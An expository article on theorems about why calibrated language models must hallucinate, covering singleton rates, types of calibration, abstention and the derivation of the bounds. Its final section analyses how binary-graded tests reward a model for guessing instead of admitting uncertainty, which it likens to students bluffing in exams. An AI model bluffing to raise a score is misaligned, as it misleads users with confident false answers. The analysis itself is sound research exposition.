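# Abstention and deliberate miscalibration as ways around calibration-based lower bounds on hallucination

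## Calibration, abstention and the claim that models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate if its probabilities match those of the text it learned from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can decline to answer. A model can avoid the minimum rate in both theorems in two ways. It can abstain, which means giving a response such as "I don't know" that contains no answer and does not count as an error. Or it can be miscalibrated, which means its probabilities differ from those of the training text. Researchers disagree about what abstention and miscalibration achieve, what drawbacks they have, and whether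 a model can abstain without also being miscalibrated.

### Base models and post-training

A language model is a probability distribution over text. The log-probability it gives a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of each word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word) given the words before it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters to make a very large body of text as probable as they can. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the training documents. The result is a base model. Nobody labels the documents as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the second theorem, points out. The model has to approximate the whole distribution from examples of fluent language alone.

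The resulting distribution can be used to predict text or to generate it, and these uses have different requirements. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a reasonable probability. On a phone keyboard, for instance, it is helpful if the model offers "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". But a program that samples from the same model to generate text will produce sentences about who ate what, where and when, and nearly all of them will be false because they don't describe real meals. Pretraining optimises the model's probabilities for prediction, and generation uses the same probabilities.

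A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free training set. Kalai and colleagues set both aside because pretraining aims to approximate the distribution of text, and both do so poorly. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would not err either, but learning that distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. The theorems cover the realistic case in between, where a model fits the distribution fairly well from a finite sample.

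A base model continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it, either on example dialogues or by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses and trains it to produce ones that score higher. Reducing hallucination is often one of the aims. Reinforcement learning optimises something other than cross-entropy, so it may remove properties that the base model has because of its pretraining loss.

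### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Base models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open, since spelling and punctuation follow patterns. Arithmetic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, also follow from rules that a model can in principle learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for hallucination on such systematic facts. Arbitrary facts, of which birthdays are the standard example, are not determined by anything else in the training data. Knowing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough pictures, but it can't learn to tell an animal's birthday from a photograph, however many it is trained on.

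In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues tried the example on DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model. They asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told the model to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

The theorems depend on the probability that the next fact drawn from the training distribution does not appear in the training data. A simple way to estimate this probability is to set aside each of the n statements in the sample in turn and check whether its fact appears among the other n − 1. The fact is absent from the others only if it occurs exactly once in the full sample, so the estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once. This share is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate. The estimator goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu,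 2025) and *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) both explain it in this leave-one-out form.

If a sample holds 10,000 birthday statements and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, and roughly one in five further statements should give a birthday that the sample does not contain. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) gave a guarantee on the accuracy of estimates of this missing probability, and later work puts the likely gap at around one over the square root of n, whatever the distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can get the missing probability right to within a fixed percentage of its own value for every distribution. This seems to matter little for hallucination, because the difficulty arises where the missing probability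 is close to zero, and a lower bound built on it would be close to zero there anyway.

The rate varies widely by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches might appear only once. Research article titles, by contrast, tend to recur in indexes, on institutional web pages and on authors' CVs. If that is right, statistics alone do not force a model to invent references, a notorious kind of hallucination, and there must be another cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possibility.

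### Three meanings of calibration

The idea of calibration in both theorems comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid. His *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and the same agreement holds at every other stated probability. A plot of observed frequency against stated probability then lies on the diagonal. Dawid also noted that calibration is a weak property. A forecaster who states the long-run average frequency of rain every day is also calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

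For a language model, the counterparts of the forecast and the rain are less obvious. The literature on hallucination defines them in three different ways and uses "calibration" for all three.

A model has generative calibration when the probabilities with which it produces statements match how often those statements occur in the training distribution. If a model produces each statement in a group with probability one in a million, those statements should, on average, each make up about one millionth of the training distribution. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information rather than words because any fact can be phrased in many ways.

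This definition does not require a model's statements to be true. For example, the training distribution might include the birthday of a person called Zdan, but the training sample might miss it. A model could assign the right total probability to statements about Zdan's birthday and spread it evenly, giving each of 365 dates 1/365 of the total. In the training distribution, the true date has all of that probability and the other 364 dates have none, so the average is also 1/365 of the total. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated in the generative sense, even though 364 out of every 365 statements it produces about Zdan's birthday are false.

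The 2025 theorem requires only a coarser form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues fix one probability cut-off, take all the statements the model rates above it, and compare how often those statements occur in the training distribution with how often the model produces them. The difference is their measure of generative miscalibration. They argue that pretraining makes it small, because if a difference remained, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. In a talk on the theorem, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) described this kind of calibration as a weak form of accuracy.

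Confidence calibration is agreement between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. This is the sense of calibration closest to Dawid's. The confidence may be a number the model writes out or the probability it assigns to the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) pools different wordings of the same answer before measuring confidence. Its theory predicts that confidence calibration over meanings should emerge from standard pretraining in many settings, and that subsequent reinforcement learning can break it.

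A behaviourally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold and abstains otherwise. If the threshold is 90 per cent, it should answer when it has a 95 per cent chance of being right and say "I don't know" when it has a 60 per cent chance. Kalai and colleagues, who proposed the term "behavioural calibration", suggest stating the threshold t in the question as a confidence target, along with a scoring rule: one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

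A model can do this without stating a probability. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted this behavior as a training goal. Conversely, good confidence estimates do not by themselves produce good decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that somebody typically has to supply an external rule for turning the estimates into answers and abstentions.

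Even in the toy case, a model can have some of the three properties without the others. The model that picks a date for Zdan at random has generative calibration. It also has confidence calibration if its confidence in each date is 1/365, since that is how often it will be right. But it lacks behavioural calibration at any threshold above 1/365, because it answers when it should abstain. If post-training then makes it respond "I don't know" about Zdan, it gains behavioural calibration but loses some generative calibration, because it no longer produces birthday statements as often as they occur in the training distribution.

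Much of the dispute over what models lose in post-training conflates these meanings of calibration. Both theorem papers reprint the same chart from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report, in which calibration is good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. The chart plots the model's confidence in the options of a multiple-choice test, so it shows confidence calibration, whereas the theorems are about generative calibration. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge the mismatch in their caption.

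### The lower bound and its subtracted term

For arbitrary facts, both theorems imply roughly that the hallucination rate is at least about the singleton rate minus generative miscalibration. Further corrections are small when the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model with good generative calibration should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts.

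Intuitively, a generatively calibrated model must give the statements outside its training data about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution, and the singleton rate estimates that amount. For arbitrary facts, nothing in the data separates the true statements in this group from the false ones. Because there are far more false statements, they receive almost all of this probability.

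Deliberate miscalibration and abstention both lower the bound by increasing the miscalibration term, which is subtracted. If generative miscalibration is also 20 per cent in the birthday example, the bound drops to zero, and the theorem no longer rules out a model that never errs. A model can depart from the training distribution directly, for example by producing only facts that the training data contain. It can also respond "I don't know" where the training text would have given an answer. This moves probability from answers to abstentions, which counts as miscalibration under the theorem. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, miscalibration makes a low hallucination rate possible but does not guarantee it, and a badly miscalibrated model may well hallucinate more than a calibrated one.

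People have drawn different conclusions from this lower bound. Kalai and Vempala interpret it as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues emphasize abstention and argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They note that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever those cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Another view is that a developer might deliberately introduce some miscalibration to reduce false statements, since the bound falls as generative miscalibration rises.

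One objection to relying on abstention is that it replaces false answers with missing ones. OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate this. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. Errors fell by 49 percentage points, but correct answers did not increase, and coverage, the share of questions a model answers, fell from 99 per cent to 48 per cent.

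## The view that less fabrication costs calibration

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem is the main support for the view that a language model can fabricate less only by giving up some generative calibration. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, because its proof refers only to the training data and the probabilities the finished model assigns to statements. It also assumes error-free training text, unchanging facts and no misleading prompts, which ought to make hallucination easy to avoid. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real models might hallucinate less than this simplified setting implies, for instance because real documents often contain several facts each.

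### The setting and its assumptions

In the theorem's setting, each document contains at most one statement of fact. The training distribution p gives each statement the probability that a randomly drawn document contains it, in any wording, and g is the corresponding distribution for text the model generates. Pooling the wordings matters because calibration at the level of words has little bearing on facts. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, have well-calibrated probabilities for single words, yet hallucination was never a major problem with them because they mostly produce gibberish.

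Some documents contain no facts. Kalai and Vempala assign these an "empty fact", written ⊥, which always counts as true. Any other statement is true if it has nonzero probability under p and false otherwise. Das and Srivastava note in *Innovation* (2026) that truth in this sense has nothing to do with meaning. Under this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that Wikipedia does not contain.

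The proof also assumes sparsity and regularity. Sparsity means that false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s, where s depends on the type of fact. Regularity means that, given the training data, all statements not in the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under p.

Real facts are rarely perfectly regular. If the training data show that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, that rules out every other lunch for her that day. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, but one correction term in the bound becomes r times larger. The bound is useless when r is very large, as it is for people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, because a model can learn the habit and predict their lunches correctly.

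### The bound

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, Corollary 1 in their paper, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

g(H) ≥ singleton rate − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the hallucination rate, meaning the total probability that the model gives to the set H of false statements.
- The singleton rate is the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once.
- Mis(g, p) is the model's generative miscalibration, a number between 0 and 1.
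- s is the sparsity of the facts, so e^(−s) is at least the ratio of true statements to false ones.
- n is the number of training documents.
- δ is a failure probability, which the reader can choose. A smaller δ gives a more certain bound with larger corrections. (In the 2025 paper the same letter stands for generative miscalibration.)

Suppose there are a million false statements about lunches for every true one, the training set holds 100 million documents, and half of them report a lunch that no other document reports. At δ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points. With 99 per cent probability, the hallucination rate is then at least 49.9 per cent minus generative miscalibration.

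*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study of the theorem, treats both corrections as negligible for realistic amounts of data. But the sparsity correction does not shrink as the data grow, and for birthdays it is large. With 364 false dates for each true one, the correction at δ = 0.01 is 82 percentage points, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20 per cent. In the 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues, the corresponding correction is only 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

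### Generative miscalibration as a distance

To compute Mis(g, p), Kalai and Vempala put all statements to which the model gives equal probability in the same bin. They then average the training distribution within each bin, dividing the bin's total probability equally among its statements. Mis(g, p) is the total variation distance between the model and this averaged distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any set of statements.

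If the number of bins is unlimited, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each bin's share of the training distribution and its share of the model's output. Kalai and Vempala also define a version with a fixed number of bins, each covering a roughly equal share of the model's output, and the bound holds for any number of bins.

The averaging makes this a lenient standard. If a model gives every possible statement the same probability, all statements fall into one bin. That bin contains all the probability in both distributions, so the model's generative miscalibration is zero, even though almost everything it states is false.

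### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

The proof compares the probability that the model gives to unseen statements (those absent from the training data) with their probability under p, called the missing facts.

Averaging the training distribution can move probability away from unseen statements only in bins that also contain seen ones. Each seen statement in such a bin can take over at most the average probability of an unseen statement, and regularity limits the expected value of that average to one divided by the number of unseen statements. The total expected loss is therefore at most the ratio of seen to unseen statements, which sparsity keeps below e^(−s). Averaging can also move probability from seen statements to unseen ones, as it does for the model that treats all statements alike, but this adds nothing to the loss. The averaged distribution thus gives unseen statements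 at least about as much probability as the missing facts have.

The probabilities that the model and the averaged distribution give to any set of statements differ by at most Mis(g, p), by the definition of total variation distance. If Mis(g, p) is zero, the model also gives unseen statements at least about as much probability as the missing facts.

Nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. Under regularity every unseen statement has the same chance of being true, and under sparsity that chance is at most e^(−s). Das and Srivastava describe a choice between scattering and spiking. The model can scatter its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or spike it on a few, which are almost certainly false because the model has no basis for picking true ones.

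These steps give a bound that holds on average, with an expected error of at most 2e^(−s). Kalai and Vempala turn it into a bound that holds with high probability by using Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. This produces the term 3e^(−s)/δ. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the missing facts from the singleton rate.

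### A calibrated model at the lower limit

Kalai and Vempala show that generatively calibrated models need not hallucinate at well above the singleton rate. They construct a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates at the singleton rate itself. The algorithm memorises every fact in the training data and computes the singleton rate. It then divides a total probability equal to that rate evenly among all unseen statements, and the rest evenly among the memorised facts.

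The resulting model hallucinates at no more than the singleton rate, because it makes unseen statements only that often. It has just two bins, seen and unseen, so its generative miscalibration equals the error in using the singleton rate to estimate the missing facts. With probability 1 − δ, this error is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), or 0.07 percentage points for 100 million documents at δ = 0.01. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it shows that the lower bound cannot be much improved in general.

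### The price of not hallucinating

Rearranging the bound gives a minimum for generative miscalibration:

Mis(g, p) ≥ singleton rate − g(H) − the two corrections

A model that never hallucinates must therefore have generative miscalibration of at least about the singleton rate. If the singleton rate for lunches is 50 per cent, a model that hallucinates on only 10 per cent of its statements must have generative miscalibration of at least about 40 percentage points. These are minimums, and actual models may be more miscalibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* reports that treating the bound as an equality gave coefficients that varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

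Some simple models show how much calibration can be lost. The first only repeats facts from its training data. It gives all unseen statements zero probability, so they share a bin, and the training distribution gives that bin at least the total probability of the missing facts. The model's output must exceed the training distribution by the same total amount in the other bins. The miscalibration, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across bins, is therefore at least the probability of the missing facts, and equals it if the model repeats all its training facts equally often.

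A model that produces only text without facts also never hallucinates. All of its output falls in the bin ⊥, and none falls in the other bin, which holds everything else. The training distribution gives these bins probabilities p(⊥) and 1 − p(⊥), so the model is off by 1 − p(⊥) in each, and its generative miscalibration is 1 − p(⊥). This is at least the probability of the missing facts, because the model leaves out the facts it saw in training as well as those it did not.

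The table compares several models when half of all documents contain no fact, 30 per cent contain a fact that is in the training data, and 20 per cent contain a fact that is missing from it. It uses unlimited bins and ignores estimation error.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Generative miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Makes all possible statements equally often | Almost 100% | 0 |
| Kalai and Vempala's algorithm | Just under 20% | 0 |
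| The same algorithm with half the probability on unseen statements | Just under 10% | 10% |
| Repeats everything in its training data equally often | 0 | 20% |
| Produces only text without facts | 0 | 50% |

The middle three models have the least generative miscalibration that the bound allows, one percentage point for each point of hallucination they avoid. The last model has more than twice the minimum.

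Large generative miscalibration need not make a model much worse at prediction. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise samples from an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time. Its cross-entropy loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is little compared with the information in a long document. Yet in the example above its generative miscalibration would be at least 49 percentage points. Kalai and Vempala conclude that a low pretraining loss does not by itself require a model to hallucinate, and they leave open whether a similar bound could use predictive accuracy instead of calibration.

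### Abstention as text without facts

Kalai and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper does not model "I don't know". But "I don't know" states no fact about the world, so it is natural to treat it as ⊥. The model that produces only text without facts then corresponds to one that abstains on everything.

Under this interpretation, selective abstention requires less miscalibration. Suppose a model keeps the training probabilities for every fact it has seen and abstains where the training text would have stated an unseen fact. In the example, ⊥ rises from 50 to 70 per cent of the model's output, and unseen statements fall from 20 per cent to zero. Generative miscalibration is 20 percentage points, the same as for the best repeating model, and hallucination is zero.

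A footnote in the paper helps explain why a base model rarely abstains unprompted. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt with no true completion, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A model could break off and generate an admission of ignorance, but they consider this unlikely because the training data it imitates do not contain such retractions.

The interpretation has limits. In the published version, Kalai and Vempala allow at most one fixed prompt, such as the word "Document:" at the start of every text, so the model has no question to decline. In addition, ⊥ covers greetings and poems as well as abstentions, so a model could replace all its poems with "I don't know" without changing Mis(g, p).

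### What the assumptions leave out

The rearranged bound shows that a low hallucination rate requires generative miscalibration, and Das and Srivastava asked whether miscalibration is also enough. They defined a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Assuming sparsity and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate multiplied by 1 − K/(δ|U|). Here K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of unseen statements. When |U| is much larger than K, almost every new statement is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

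So miscalibration helps only if it takes probability away from unseen statements, and only a model that never makes new statements avoids hallucination completely. Das and Srivastava also trained small word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about factual errors, since the human and AI judges decided whether each output could pass as a review, not whether it was true.

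Both results depend on regularity, which leaves almost no room for new statements that are true. To study scientific discovery, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relaxed regularity in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. A model then makes between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) discoveries for every hallucination on the frontier. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination. A generatively calibrated model with 20 per cent missing facts that kept all its new statements on the frontier could then hallucinate at a rate of about 10 per cent.

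Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. Models trained on sets with more singletons made more correct proposals on test data that postdated the models' knowledge. In such fields, a model that suppressed all new statements would lose discoveries as well as falsehoods. It would lose very little for facts about people's lunches and birthdays, because its new statements about these are almost never true.

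Researchers have found a related trade-off without using calibration. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines whether a generator that produces only valid strings can also have breadth, meaning that with enough training data it can produce every valid string it has not seen. According to Kalai and colleagues, such work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce some valid ones. At one extreme, a model that only repeats its training data produces no invalid strings but has no breadth.

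### Post-training and the cost in calibration

The theorem explains hallucination in real models only if pretraining produces good generative calibration. In *When calibration goes awry*, a talk on the 2024 theorem, Kalai said that the pretraining loss naturally encourages it. The closest large-scale evidence comes from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which measured confidence calibration in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It defined a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the most common meaning. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well on all four question sets.

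The researchers explain this with the same kind of argument that Kalai and colleagues use for generative calibration, which is that pretraining should not miss an easy way to reduce loss. But the researchers did not measure Mis(g, p), which Kalai and Vempala say is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models. The case that real base models have low generative miscalibration therefore rests largely on theory.

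Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. They consider it consistent with how developers already use post-training, which reduces hallucination but makes models less calibrated. When presenting the later theorem of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala likewise said that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

The tradeoff between fabrication and calibration follows from the theorem only if post-training adds no information about which unseen statements are true, because the bound applies to algorithms that learn from the n training documents alone. If human raters correct a model's answers, the model can learn facts that those documents do not contain, and its hallucination rate can fall without increasing generative miscalibration. But raters would have to supply missing arbitrary facts more or less one at a time,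 so their corrections are unlikely to reduce the tradeoff much.

How much the lost calibration matters is also debatable. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises the theorem for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates text. A model that is 70 per cent sure of an answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer, but matching its output to its confidence would mean giving it only 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala could accept much of this, since they justify calibration as a requirement for predicting text and distinguish prediction from generation. On that reading, the calibration lost in post-training is a property that a text predictor needs but an assistant may not.

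## The view that a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues' simplest argument that hallucination is not inevitable is a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. They conclude that only base models have to hallucinate. The program does not contradict the theorems because it is a very poor model of ordinary text, in which people answer many questions that no such database covers.

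Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable assume a system that must answer every question. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers yes-or-no questions in fields as expressive as computer programming or arithmetic. A program that must answer all of them will get some wrong, for the same reason that no program can predict whether every other program will halt. A program that may abstain can avoid all errors by always abstaining, but the set of questions it can answer correctly is still limited. For example, no program can answer yes to every provable statement of arithmetic and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. This limit does not affect a database with a fixed list of questions.

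### Abstention in the training data

Kalai and colleagues obtain a lower bound on hallucination even when the model can abstain and abstentions appear in the training data. The theorems are easy to misread as assuming a model that always answers, in which case the option of abstaining would remove the bound. Kalai and Vempala did leave abstention out in 2024, because their main setting has no questions to decline.

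In the Arbitrary Facts model, each training example consists of a prompt c and a response. Each prompt has a set of possible answers, and exactly one is chosen at random to be correct, independently of all other prompts. The training response to c is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c, so it is never wrong. A model can respond "I don't know" to any prompt, and this never counts as an error.

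The definition of the singleton rate, sr, changes slightly to account for abstentions. A prompt is now a singleton if exactly one training example answers it, however many others contain "I don't know". A question about Zdan's birthday that appears four times in the training data is a singleton if one response is a date and the other three are abstentions, but not if all four are abstentions. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, including the abstentions, so it cannot exceed the share of examples that contain an answer. If nine in ten training examples are abstentions, the singleton rate is at most 10 per cent.

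Two assumptions in the theoretical model favour the learner: each answer can be written in only one way, and users' questions come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher when either one fails.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

Theorem 2 in the paper applies to any learning algorithm and holds with probability at least 99 per cent:

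err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the model's hallucination rate, meaning the probability that it gives a wrong answer to a randomly drawn prompt.
- sr is the singleton rate.
- min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.
- N is the number of training examples.
- δ is the model's generative miscalibration, measured at a single probability cut-off.

For birthdays, each prompt has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If there are 100 million training examples, the third term is about 0.015. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the hallucination rate would then be at least about 0.18 − δ.

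The third term shrinks slowly. With a million examples it is about 0.12, which lowers the bound to roughly 0.08 − δ. With 100,000 examples it exceeds the singleton rate, and the bound is useless.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a calibrated model that nearly reaches it. If the training data contain an answer to a prompt, the model memorises the answer, then either gives it or abstains, in the same proportions as the training text. For any other prompt, it abstains with probability 1 − α_c, which also matches the training text, and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. This model has δ = 0 and, in the birthday example, hallucinates on at most 20.1 per cent of prompts.

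This model abstains exactly as often as the training text does, yet it hallucinates at about the singleton rate. The people who wrote the training text abstained when they did not know the answer, or for reasons of their own. To avoid hallucinating, the model would need to abstain when the answer was missing from its sample. If the training text answers 70 per cent of questions about Zdan's birthday and the date is missing from the model's sample, the model will name a random date 70 per cent of the time.

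### From recognising errors to producing them

The proof compares generating responses with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test cases come from the training distribution, so their responses are valid. The other half pair a prompt with a randomly chosen wrong answer. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, which is 1/364 for birthdays, and rejecting it otherwise.

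Theorem 1 relates the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. In the Arbitrary Facts model it is two, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a wrong date, which happens when the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. Wrong dates make up half of the test cases for each prompt, in equal shares, so each one accounts for half of 1/364 of the cases. The model therefore states the wrongly accepted dates at least twice as often as they appear in the test cases.

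The classifier may also reject a valid response because the model gives it a probability of 1/364 or less. The model's total probability for responses at or below this cut-off differs from the training text's by at most δ. Very little of that probability can go to valid responses, since each prompt has only two and each gets at most 1/364, so the rest goes to errors. The two terms subtracted in Theorem 1 come from this step.

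Kalai and colleagues get from Theorem 1 to the singleton rate by considering prompts whose answers are missing from the training data. The model's probabilities cannot depend on these answers, so we can treat them as if they were chosen at random after training. Suppose the answers are dates, and the classifier accepts a tenth of all dates for one person. It then rejects the correct date with probability 90 per cent and accepts a random wrong date with probability 10 per cent, which averages to a misclassification rate of 50 per cent. The average is the same whatever share of dates it accepts. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about the probability of the missing facts, which the singleton rate estimates.

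Theorem 1 also covers errors not caused by missing data. For example, the training text might contain encrypted messages with their correct decryptions. If the encryption is secure, no feasible classifier can tell right decryptions from wrong ones, so a calibrated model will give wrong decryptions almost every time. A model could instead respond "I don't know" to all such prompts, but then its δ would be 1, the largest possible value.

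A model can also make errors because it is poorly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to give a number only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably. In this case a better model avoids the error without abstaining. For multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that has no calibration term.

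### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Let a be the probability that a response drawn from the model is one it rates above the cut-off, and let b be the same probability for a response drawn from the training text. Then δ = |a − b|. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling from both and comparing the shares above the cut-off. Kalai and Vempala's measure, by contrast, is computationally intractable for many models.

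Kalai and colleagues argue that training with the cross-entropy loss makes δ small. Suppose one multiplies the probability of every response above the cut-off by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. For a single prompt, this changes the loss by

log(1 + (s − 1)a) − b log s

The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the higher probability of the responses above the cut-off. At s = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is a − b. If a and b differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The same holds for many prompts if a and b are averages over them.

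For example, the model might give 50 per cent of its probability to responses above the cut-off when the training text gives them 60 per cent. Setting s to 1.5 raises the model's share to 60 per cent and reduces the loss. This correction only adjusts the total probability of a group of responses that the model already rates as likely, so the model does not need to learn any new facts.

The argument assumes that the model's parameters can produce something close to this rescaling and that training gets near a local minimum. Both assumptions are plausible for large models, but neither is guaranteed. A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every possible response the same probability has a δ of zero. This makes the theorem stronger, because it applies even to models that are calibrated only in this minimal sense.

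### Abstaining more often than the training text

When Vempala presented the theorem from his paper with Kalai and colleagues, he raised the obvious objection that a model could always say "I don't know" and never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because such a model has a large δ. If the training text answers 90 per cent of prompts and abstains on the rest, a model that always abstains gives all of its probability to a response that the training text gives only 10 per cent of the time, so its δ is 0.9.

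Selective abstention causes less miscalibration, as it does under Kalai and Vempala's measure. If the missing facts have a probability of 20 per cent, a model that abstains only on prompts whose answers it has not seen has a δ of 0.20, just enough to lower the bound to zero or slightly below.

The differences between a and b can cancel out across prompts, but this does not get around the bound. To offset its extra abstentions, the model would have to move probability below the cut-off on other prompts. Since those prompts have only two valid responses each, nearly all of that probability would go to wrong answers.

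Some extra abstentions leave δ unchanged. If a model gives Einstein's correct birthday with high probability, and ten percentage points of that probability move to "I don't know", both responses can stay above the cut-off. The model then departs from the training text but avoids no hallucinations. An abstention lowers the bound when it replaces a guess, and a model that replaces its guesses must abstain more often than its training text does, which is a form of generative miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and write that models which do not err must not be calibrated.

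### Why post-trained models still guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this binary grading, a model that guesses a birthday it doesn't know has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining.

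Their Observation 1 states the general result that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right. This is because the set of possible responses is finite and at least one of them earns a point, so the test-taker must give at least one answer a positive chance of being right. That answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

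A model that never hallucinates because it abstains whenever it is unsure will score lower on nearly every binary test than an otherwise identical model that guesses in those cases. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and suggest that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while models are always taking tests. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still raise a model's score when its search finds nothing.

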